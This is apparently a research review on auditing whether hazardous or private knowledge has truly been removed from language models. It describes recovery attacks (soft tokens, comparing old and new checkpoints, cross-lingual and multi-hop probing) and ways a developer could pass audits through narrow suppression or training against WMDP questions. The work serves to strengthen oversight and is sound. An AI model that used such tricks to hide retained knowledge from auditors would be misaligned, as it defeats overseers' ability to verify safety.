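$$g_t = \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} g_t$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta_u$ is the unlearned one, $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer and $A$ is the set of its token positions. Suppose an answer has three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the unlearned model gives them 0.08, 0.05 and 0.9. The first two tokens have each become ten times less likely, which contributes 2.30 apiece, and the third contributes nothing. The average gap $G$ is about 1.54.

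The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answer from the retain set. For example, if two forget-set answers have gaps of 1.54 and 0.20, and two retain-set answers have gaps of 0.04 and 0.30, the forget-set answer has the larger gap in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75.

The score depends only on the order of the gaps, so a model can score almost perfectly without forgetting much. After gradient ascent on the smallest forget set, the eight-billion-weight model had an audit score of 0.983 but still reproduced more than 70 per cent of the new content words in the answers it was supposed to have forgotten. The reported scores also use whichever of four statistics separates the two sets best for each method, which inflates them. An auditor should choose the statistic beforehand and report the size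 of the gap along with the score.

In the full system that Tiwary and colleagues propose, the score is even weaker evidence of removal, because the original model still writes the answers and the unlearned model only helps check them. If a draft's gap exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the draft's content words and tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails, it returns the one with the smallest gap, so a flagged answer can still reach the user.

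The deployed system may therefore still contain the knowledge even when the audit score is very good, though this is an inference from the design, not a result that Tiwary and colleagues report. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this inference by noting that methods acting only on decoding leave the weights unchanged, so an auditor with white-box access can recover the original information immediately. The auditor therefore has to establish which weights produce the product's answers, as well as which weights the developer submitted for comparison.

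### What the two versions reveal together

Anyone who steals the pre-removal checkpoint has the knowledge without attacking the unlearned model. Robustness tests can leave this case out. For instance, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes that the strongest attacker can download and fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original nor any earlier checkpoint. Good results under that assumption don't apply if the old checkpoint leaks.

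Having both versions of a model can reveal more than having the old one alone. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum to explain the basic problem. If a total is 100 before Alice deletes her entry and 88 afterwards, her entry was 12. Perfect retraining does not help, because the new total is already what it would have been without her. A deletion can also expose someone else's data. The median of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 is 8. If Alice deletes the 12, the published median becomes 5 (taking the lower of the two middle values), and Alice learns that another person's number is 5.

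Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned models on several collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set. For most collections, the simulated attacker knew the first half of each passage in the forget set and tried to recover the rest. For the synthetic patient records, the attacker started from details such as a name and date of birth. The table shows how often the recovered text exactly matched the original.

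| Forgotten text and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The biology papers came from WMDP's retain set, so they covered general biology and not weapons. Recent fine-tuning had also exposed the models to the texts two or three times, which probably makes exact recall easier than for something read once in pretraining. The advantage of having both versions shrank as the original model memorised more, because most of the text could then be recovered from the original alone.

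Exact recovery matters most for patient records, or for a laboratory protocol that needs exact quantities. For general help with dangerous biology, the old checkpoint alone poses nearly all the danger. But Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use output probabilities saved from the old model before the removal, without either model's weights, if the new model also returns probabilities. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the forget set contained reduced the leak only slightly. Adding noise during training worked better but ruined the model's performance on retained material.

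The weights can leak information about the forgotten data in a similar way. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) explain in *WARP* that approximate unlearning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and that this movement resembles the gradient of the forgotten examples. In their tests on image classifiers, attackers with both versions of the model could use this movement to identify and reconstruct forgotten images. Their defence moves the weights further without changing the predictions, and it reduced the advantage of attackers with full access by up to 92 per cent. It would also make an auditor's work harder, because a long distance between the two checkpoints would then be even weaker evidence of removal.

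For language models, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing defences have limited effect on such leaks. Some audits depend on these leaks. In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, the verifier reconstructs training samples from the model before and after unlearning and compares the results, a method that someone trying to steal the data could also use.

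### Who should run the comparison

These studies do not test ways to let an auditor benefit from the old checkpoint without creating a new risk of theft, so the arguments for each option are based on reasoning rather than test results.

The developer could run the comparison itself, using the auditor's questions and code, and return the results. The developer would keep the weights, but the auditor would have to trust the reported scores. Overstating the original model's biology score would make any later recovery look smaller, and understating its general ability would hide the damage caused by unlearning. Tiwary and colleagues' audit has this weakness by design, since the provider computes the score.

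With hosted queries, the auditor would put its own questions to the old model on the developer's servers. This is enough to measure the ceiling and the collateral damage, and because the auditor can change its questions as it goes, the developer would find it harder to fake results. The service should not return the probabilities of every possible next token, given what Wu and colleagues could do with them. The auditor needs only one number for each answer it submits to compute the log-probability gap, although many queries could still reveal more than the developer intended. For internal comparisons, the developer could run the auditor's probes and return their error rates, keeping the activations private.

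The developer could still connect the service to a different model. This is harder if the developer deposits a hash of the checkpoint with the auditor or a regulator before the removal starts. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. Someone the auditor trusts, or a secure enclave, then has to confirm that the hosted model matches the hash. A match does not prove that the checkpoint was the real predecessor of the released model, because the developer could have hashed a decoy, though a decoy trained separately would usually have weights very far from those of the released model. Depositing a hash takes almost no effort, but the developer has to do it before anyone knows whether there will be an audit.

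Deleting the checkpoint from before removal once the audit is done would shorten the time in which someone could steal it. It would also prevent another auditor from repeating the comparison when better attacks appear, and nobody can prove that no copy survives. Earlier checkpoints from the same training run may hold the same knowledge, so deleting one file may achieve little. Deletion is worth requiring as a security measure, on a date that leaves time for a second audit, but it is not evidence that the released model lacks the knowledge.

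For hazardous biology, the best compromise is probably hosted access to the original checkpoint, with its hash deposited by the developer beforehand. The developer's fine-tuning service should also accept that checkpoint, so that the auditor can measure the ceiling after identical training. Giving the auditor the file would mainly allow unplanned internal comparisons, which seems too small a gain to justify a second copy of the most dangerous version. If the original weights are already public, as they were for the Llama model that Che and colleagues used, secrecy has no purpose, and the auditor can download them and run every comparison on its own machines.

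## Reference models when no pre-removal checkpoint can be used

An auditor often has no earlier copy of the model to compare with. The developer may have deleted the pre-removal checkpoint or may refuse to host it, and a model trained on filtered data never had one. The auditor can still attack the model, but without a comparison cannot tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the attack.

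### Recovering knowledge the model never had

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses *soft tokens*, embeddings that the auditor sets freely. They appended soft tokens to a question and used gradients to adjust them until the model gave a chosen answer. If 3,000 adjustments were not enough, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. An unlearned model ought to need more soft tokens than a model that still knows the answer.

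A Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors, needed 2.95 soft tokens on average. Seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The base model, which had never been trained on the invented authors, needed 3.07. Without that comparison, an auditor would conclude that all seven unlearning methods had failed.

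The attack could make a model write almost anything. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. Because the characters came from a set of 94, 150 of them contain just under 1,000 bits of information. A soft token in a model of this size consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision, which is more than enough to encode the answer in the prompt. The auditor also has to know the answer in advance, because the attack optimises the prompt to produce it.

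Che and colleagues' perturbations avoid the crudest form of this error, since one fixed change has to work on many new questions and can't contain all the answers. The change may still teach the model to guess better. *Deep Ignorance* tested a similar attack on models trained on filtered data. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the attack may have taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An auditor who had no model known to lack the knowledge for comparison could easily have reported the higher scores as evidence of hidden biology knowledge.

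The remedy is to also run every attack on a reference model. But *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an outside verifier generally has no independent model trained without the data.

### What an ignorant model looks like

The models from *Deep Ignorance* are the closest thing to a public reference for hazardous biology. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained each 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were for an *annealing* stage with more scientific and instructional text.

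Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which reduced the share dropped to about 5 per cent. The comparison model was unfiltered, with the same design and number of training tokens.

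The researchers also adjusted the WMDP-Bio test to limit shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, and three other language models got 405 questions right from the answer choices alone. The first column of results excludes those 405 questions. In the second, the model rates each answer separately. Guessing would score 25 per cent in both.

| Model | Multiple choice, no shortcut questions | Answers rated separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
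|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

After this cleaning, the filtered models still scored 34 to 35 per cent on multiple choice. On the full benchmark they scored 40 to 41 per cent, and the unfiltered model scored 53 per cent. Some hazardous text may have slipped through the filter, but the near-chance results in the second column suggest that most of the score above chance comes from test-taking skill. An auditor who expects a model without the knowledge to score 25 per cent on the usual test would therefore wrongly conclude that a truthful developer had made a false claim.

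The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning each one on the WMDP-Bio forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs on each model changed all the weights, and the other two used low-rank adapters. Deeb and Roger's longest run, by comparison, had 1,570 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards.

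One of those safeguards was *circuit breaking*, which Che and colleagues tested in the form of representation rerouting. Before any fine-tuning, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and slightly better on multiple choice. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This may be the study's most useful result for an auditor. General encyclopedia articles teach a model very little specialist virology, so if the score rises sharply after such training, the knowledge was almost certainly already in the weights. Practice with the test format can't explain much of a rise either, because fine-tuning on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by only about two points each.

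Filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two defences helped, but no model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

This failure counts against a claim about a product with web search, but not against a claim about the weights alone. An auditor who used the combined attack to test for removal would get the same result from a model without the knowledge as from one with hidden knowledge.

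### The relearning curve as a standard

A reference is most informative when the auditor gives it the same fine-tuning as the model under test and compares their scores at every stage. Let $a_M(t)$ be the score of the audited model after $t$ steps, $a_R(t)$ the score of a filtered reference and $a_U(t)$ the score of its unfiltered counterpart. The auditor could report

$$K(t) = \frac{a_M(t) - a_R(t)}{a_U(t) - a_R(t)}$$

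A value of 0 means the audited model does as well as one that never learned the material, and a value of 1 means it does as well as one with nothing removed. The measure becomes unstable if long training brings the two comparison curves together, so the early part of the curve deserves the most attention.

Before any fine-tuning, the weakly filtered and unfiltered models had multiple-choice scores of 34 and 43 per cent. A comparable model that scored 38.5 per cent would have $K = 0.5$, and one that scored 25 per cent would have $K = -1$. A score so far below the weakly filtered model's should make the auditor suspicious, because a model that lacks a fact can still use hints in the answer options, but one that a developer has trained to fail on the topic may not. The models with circuit breaking fit this pattern, since they scored below the filtered models at first and their knowledge came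 back quickly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why matching the reference's answers is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. Yet when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the English-only model's speed, so the difference came from what remained in the bilingual model's old weights. They found the same effect when the skill to forget was multiplication and division. These models had only 100 million weights, but the experiment isolates the effect more cleanly than work on larger models does.

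### Choosing a reference

The ideal reference would match the audited model in size, design and training data, except for the hazardous text. Nobody has a complete list of that text, so the reference has to be trained on filtered data, and the filter makes mistakes. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures to show how hard it is to label data accurately at scale. A reference trained this way also misses a lot of harmless biology, which may make it slower to learn virology. The audited model could then relearn virology faster than the reference learns it, simply because it had kept the biology it was supposed to keep.

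More precise filtering would reduce this error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering.

They also give a reason to distrust a small reference model. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model with about 30 times less computation, and as well as their largest token-filtered model with over 7,000 times less. These factors grew with model size, so a small pair of filtered and unfiltered models understates the gap between a large pair. Only the largest models answered medical questions well enough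 for filtering to show any effect on their scores. But the trend was regular, so a developer could train several small pairs and extrapolate from them, at least for how well the models predict text.

Larger models usually learn more from the same text, so a small reference will probably relearn too slowly for a fair comparison with a large audited model. If the audited model still relearns no faster than the reference, that is good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. If it relearns faster, the cause could be hidden knowledge or just its size.

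Using an existing model as the reference costs almost nothing, but it may contain the knowledge that was supposed to be removed, and it differs from the audited model in many other ways. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini had this weakness.

A checkpoint from before the model saw the hazardous text is another cheap possibility. According to Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, developers often store intermediate checkpoints anyway, for experiments and in case training fails. Their own use for these copies is unlearning. They fine-tune the old checkpoint on the forget set, record how the weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

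$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the old checkpoint, $\theta_1$ is the same checkpoint after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method worked best with a checkpoint from shortly before the exposure, but it still helped when the checkpoint was from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier. An old checkpoint can thus provide useful information about how a text later affected the model.

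A checkpoint from before the model saw the hazardous text is a poor stand-in for the finished model because it also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards. The developer must also know when training first used that text, which Rezaei and colleagues want developers to record in an index. For material added in fine-tuning, the base model is an obvious reference. Virology text from the open web is probably scattered throughout pretraining. If so, no useful checkpoint from before exposure exists unless the developer held that text back until late in training. In a run like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a developer that held it back until annealing could build a full-size reference by repeating only the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, about 9 per cent of the run.

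| Candidate | Extra cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size sibling trained on filtered data | Roughly a whole training run | The filter also removes harmless biology |
| Several small filtered and unfiltered pairs | A small part of a run | The gap grows with size |
| Older or unrelated model | Almost none | It may know the material and differs in many ways |
| Checkpoint from before exposure | Storage and an index of the data | It is less capable overall, and may not exist |
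| The same checkpoint, with later training repeated on filtered data | The rest of the run | Errors of the filter |

### Calibrating a test against exact retraining

When the removed data came from fine-tuning, a developer can often retrain the model without it. Gulati and Wunder used retrained models to check the auditor's test before applying it to any unlearning method. They fine-tuned two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 texts each, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of those texts. On the retrained model, a membership test should not distinguish the 200 texts from others the model was not trained on, so its score (the probability of ranking a random pair correctly) should be about 0.5.

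On research abstracts, the scores were 0.474 and 0.473, close enough to accept the test. On book passages, they were 0.122 and 0.257, so an auditor relying on that test would have rejected a perfect deletion. At least for the model that scored 0.257, the likely reason was that the "unseen" passages came from a different population of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused passages from the same pool as the deleted ones, that model's score rose to 0.523.

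They also measured how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Their scale divides the change in loss on the forget set by the change that exact retraining produces, so retraining scores 1. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices scored almost exactly 0. A routine update on 200 new texts scored 0.13 for the abstracts and 0.06 for the books, so ordinary maintenance can look like a small amount of forgetting.

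With these controls in place, no tested version of three unlearning methods passed on the research abstracts. To pass, a model had to score near 0.5 on the membership test, move at least half as far on the forget set as retraining did, leave the retained texts largely unaffected and stay useful. Four of the seven settings of one method reached the right membership score on average, but their perplexity on retained texts rose at least twelvefold, so the membership test alone would have counted badly damaged models as successful deletions.

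One retrained model may not be enough. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes work at Google Research in which two models retrained on the same permitted data produced different outputs because their batch sizes differed. A standard test for any difference in outputs then flagged a safe model. Ribero's team instead tests whether the audited model's outputs are closer to those of the retrained model or the original. This test uses only samples of outputs, so answers saved from the original model before the removal could perhaps stand in for it if it has been deleted, but the auditor would still need the retrained model.

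Gulati and Wunder's results come from small models and fine-tuning data, and they caution that their thresholds may not carry over to pretraining. An auditor should still check how a test treats a model of known history before using it to judge anyone else's. Their answer to the cost of retraining is also sensible, since the retraining is used to check the audit and need not be repeated for every deletion request.

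### Audits that claim to need no reference

In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a framework inspired by "proof of ignorance". They say it doesn't require a retrained baseline, a large collection of specially trained comparison models or changes to the original training. They tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets and report that the framework reliably distinguishes successful from failed unlearning, withstands attempts to fake unlearning and extends to large language models.

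If this holds at frontier scale, it would remove the largest cost in this kind of audit. But one of its results conflicts with other tests. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on fine-tuning can unlearn effectively, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues found strong traces of the removed data after further training on the retain set alone. Fine-tuning also failed Ribero's test, although Ribero's team used simplified versions of the methods. Because the implementations and definitions of forgetting differ, we cannot tell from these results which test is wrong. Finding out would require running all three tests on models whose history is known, which again means training reference models.

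*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses wrong answers as the control, so it needs no second model. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Someone who knows nothing about the crime has no reason to react differently. The adapted test compares a model's activations on the correct answer with its activations on the wrong ones. The paper says that the method works only on models not trained to evade it. This is a serious limitation for unlearning, because methods such as RMU deliberately alter activations on the forbidden topic and could defeat the test even if the developer never intended to. For now, this kind of test is therefore better at detecting hidden knowledge than at confirming its absence.

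### Who would pay

One full training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors, or five days on 128 of them. Filtering the training data added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. A public body could afford that, but the computation grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 280 times as much, or more than four million processor-hours, and the developer may have no plan to sell it.

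Lee and colleagues add noise to the weights of an unlearned model, then retrain it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model relearned the removed knowledge as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. But the resulting model is itself a product of unlearning, so an auditor could not assume it lacks the knowledge and would have to test it against another reference model.

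Only the developer has the data, code and hardware to train a closely matched reference model, so it would presumably have to pay most of the cost. It would also have a reason to train the reference badly, because if some hazardous text leaked into the training data, the reference would relearn faster and the audited model would seem to retain less hazardous knowledge than it does. The auditor would therefore need evidence of how the developer trained the reference, which the weights alone cannot provide.

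A publicly funded reference avoids that conflict of interest. Anyone can download the *Deep Ignorance* models, many with intermediate checkpoints, and use them to check whether an attack produces false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* withheld the text it filtered out, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the difference between the models. The models are also weak by current standards and have no chat training, so their curves can't serve as a pass mark for a frontier model.

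Requiring a full-size reference model for every frontier audit would be excessive. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to train several small filtered and unfiltered pairs on its own data, with the auditor choosing the sizes and watching the training, and use the public models to check the attacks. The case for paying for a full-size reference is much stronger if the developer wants to publish a frontier model's weights on the grounds that the model lacks the removed knowledge. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them if the extrapolation from the small pairs turns out to be wrong.

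## Forget sets supplied by the developer or tests built by the auditor

An auditor who compares a model with an old checkpoint or a reference model needs test questions, which can come from the developer's forget set or be written by the auditor. A model can pass a test drawn from the forget set because the developer suppressed only its answers to those questions. An auditor who writes questions without seeing the set may ask about things the developer never claimed to remove.

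### What the forget set shows and what it exposes

A developer that claims to have removed "hazardous virology" from a model may have used 50,000 scientific papers or 500 quiz questions to do it. The forget set shows an auditor which was used, what wording the developer trained against, and which topics covered by the claim are missing from the set. The auditor can also use the set to train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger did.

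Gaps can come from the form of a text as well as its subject. The hazardous examples in *Deep Ignorance* were scientific papers, and the researchers worried that a classifier trained on them would miss the same content in a lecture transcript or an exam. So they had a language model rewrite every paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and trained the classifier on those too. An auditor can check whether a developer's examples cover different forms only by seeing them.

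Disclosing a forget set is risky because a set for dangerous biology may amount to a curated reading list. Training on a forget set is also among the most direct ways to reverse the unlearning. Even WMDP, whose questions are meant to be harmless proxies, restricts its biology forget set of 24,453 documents to researchers who apply for access. When individuals have asked for deletion, the set consists of the records they wanted erased. A company may also regard its choice of documents as a trade secret. Withholding the set still leaves some privacy risk, since Tang and colleagues proved for simple models that an audit by queries can expose similar records in the retained data.

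### How narrow suppression passes a test

Most unlearning methods make certain answers less likely after certain prompts, so a differently worded prompt may still elicit the fact. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls each way of eliciting the fact an *access path*, including paraphrases, translations, other scripts and encoded questions.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model that unlearns one set of questions about scientific claims also fails other questions about the same claims. They extracted claims from papers in the training data of OLMo, whose training corpus is public. For each claim they generated multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion-and-reason questions, then divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims. After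 they unlearned one set of computer-science questions with a low-rank adapter, OLMo's exact-match score fell from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent on that set, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 per cent on the other. An auditor who had only the developer's questions would have reported substantial forgetting, even though the model could still answer other questions about the same claims.

But when Paul and colleagues unlearned the second set instead, OLMo's score fell further on the first set than on the second. On medical claims, one method made a Llama model forget both sets, with scores falling from 71.9 to 26.7 per cent on the questions used for unlearning and from 56.5 to 15.4 per cent on the others. The model's general-knowledge score on MMLU also fell, from 64.8 to 47.3 per cent, while its scores on the two retain sets rose, presumably because the method trained on those questions. An auditor therefore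 needs its own questions to measure damage as well as forgetting.

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, treat a model's failure to answer one wording of a question as weak evidence of forgetting, and a consistent decline across equivalent wordings as better evidence. Their benchmark has one core question and three paraphrases for each fact, and they average the four scores. Several wordings in one format may still not be enough, because *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that forgetting trained in one question format often fails to carry over to other tasks.

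Changing the language can also bring back facts that seemed forgotten. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented facts in one language, unlearned them in the same language, and tested them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer under the unlearned model ($U$), a reference model trained only on the retain set ($O$) and the model before unlearning ($FT$). A value of 0 matches the reference and 1 means that nothing has changed. They stopped each unlearning run once it had closed at least 95 per cent of the gap in the language they were unlearning.

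| Method | Other languages with at least 90% of access removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

Most of the languages where unlearning transferred worst had little training text, but Russian and Chinese were also in this group, so an auditor can't assume that unlearning transfers well to widely used languages. The script can matter too. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, and the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

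*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) compared ten languages for both unlearning and testing. On English questions, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.98 to 0.00 after unlearning in English, but only to 0.78 after unlearning in Hindi. A model that had never seen the facts gave 0.09, so unlearning in English lowered the probability further than ignorance of the facts would. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) also found that, for every base language it examined, some facts had become inaccessible in that language but survived in languages not used in the unlearning.

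Tests with images give a similar result. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested models that accept both images and text, using questions that were not used in the unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on image questions about the forgotten subjects fell from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent, but on text-only questions it fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent.

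They also compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning settings, the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. This supports the earlier concern about demonstrations on freshly taught facts and suggests that the language results above, which mostly rely on such facts, may make unlearning look easier than it is.

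Answering a multi-step question can require a fact that the question doesn't ask for. If a developer has made a model forget where Marie Curie was born, an auditor could ask which river flows through her birthplace. A model that reliably answers such questions with "the Vistula" probably still connects her with Warsaw. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with multi-step questions. Facts the models were supposed to have forgotten leaked through other chains of reasoning, and multi-step questions sometimes recovered them more easily than direct ones.

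### Finding the forget set from the model

An auditor who is refused the forget set can look for signs of it in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version and break each difference into directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

The training changed the layer's output most along the directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. They then run ordinary chat transcripts through the model and select those whose activations align unusually strongly, positively or negatively, with one of these directions.

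They first tested whether the method could flag questions on topics they already knew the model had unlearned. It flagged 91 per cent of completions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95 per cent for one protected by circuit breaking, but only 36 per cent for a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU. At most 1.8 per cent of ordinary conversations triggered a false alarm. In a more open-ended test, they read the most extreme transcripts from a large mixture of chats. Many of the Harry Potter model's transcripts were about Harry Potter.

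Zhong and Raghunathan's method can reveal a topic only if the transcripts contain it, so an auditor looking for unlearned virology has to supply virology text. The method also needs the base model's weights. A version that works without them succeeded on some models but did little better than chance on others. The best base is the checkpoint from just before the removal, because with an earlier one, any other training done before the removal would add its own directions. Even with that checkpoint, the auditor learns roughly what the developer targeted, but not which documents the developer used.

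*FUMA*, a 2025 Stanford student project by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, tried to identify the exact question a developer had removed. It made Llama 2 models with seven billion weights forget one question and answer each, using a low-rank adapter and 600 passes over the pair. The attacker had to pick the forgotten question from five candidates.

| Evidence used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
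| Loss on the question or on sampled answers | 15–23% |
| Size of the gradient | 35–41% |
| Gradient in the adapted layers divided by gradient elsewhere | 99% |

The last method also picked the right question 90 per cent of the time from a pool of 2,878 by first narrowing the search to three topics. However, the attacker who reached 99 per cent knew that exactly one candidate had been unlearned and which layers the adapter had changed. If a developer retrained every layer, an auditor would have no unadapted layers to compare. The auditor must also already have the right question among its candidates, and finding it shows only that the developer targeted it, not that the knowledge is gone. But Mou and colleagues found that the correct candidate stood out more clearly as the forget set grew from one pair to 20, so an auditor of a real removal might have a stronger signal.

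A competition at EVALITA 2026, an Italian campaign for evaluating language technology, gave outsiders a harder version of the problem. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants received Llama models with one and three billion weights, which had been fine-tuned on biographies of fictional actors in four languages and then made to unlearn some of that data by an undisclosed method. For each actor, and in a second task for each fact, entrants had to decide whether the model had kept the information, forgotten it or never seen it. They had the weights and some labelled examples, but neither the original model nor one retrained without the data.

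The best entry scored 0.356 on macro-F1, which averages precision and recall across the three classes. Guessing at random in proportion to class size would score about 0.33. For forgotten actors alone, the best entry scored 0.177, compared with about 0.16 for such guessing. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, summarised the output scores at each token for a simple classifier, which scored between 0.28 and 0.33. They caution that patterns in the output scores may not correspond to any real mechanism of forgetting.

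Given these results, an auditor with similar tools and no comparison model should not expect to reconstruct a developer's forget set fact by fact. The results don't show that the unlearning failed, though. A perfectly forgotten fact should look like one the model never saw, so confusion between the two is partly what a developer would want.

Auditors can more easily write questions when the topic is known, as Chen and colleagues did for the Harry Potter model. However, they discarded every question that both the original and the unlearned model answered correctly, and those were the clearest examples of knowledge that had survived. Discarding them makes sense for comparing attacks, but it would understate how much a model retains. An auditor can use the original model to select questions, but should not use the unlearned model.

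### WMDP as a public substitute

For hazardous knowledge, the auditor can start with questions that experts have already written. The biology part of the WMDP benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology, viral vectors and the genetic modification of viruses. The experts chose knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so the test can be published for anyone to run. It measures knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous skill, and a model could in principle lose one without the other.

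Many of the questions can also be answered without knowing biology. *Deep Ignorance* found that choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and the three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 per cent. At least one of them probably hadn't memorised the answers, since its stated training cutoff was before WMDP's publication. Removing the 405 questions that all three got right leaves 868 that are harder to guess. Instead of those 405, the version in which a model rates each answer separately drops 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above".

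WMDP lets an auditor compare models from different developers, and a high score on the cleaned versions is a good reason to investigate further. A low score is much weaker evidence, because every developer has the questions and can train against them.

### Four ways to share a forget set

| Arrangement | What the auditor can check | Main weakness | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Scope, wording and gaps | Tempts the auditor to test only what is in the set | The whole set |
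| Random sample | Whether the contents fit the description | Rarely reveals what is missing | The sampled documents |
| Description and hash | Whether the developer later changed the set | The description may be wrong | Little beyond the topic |
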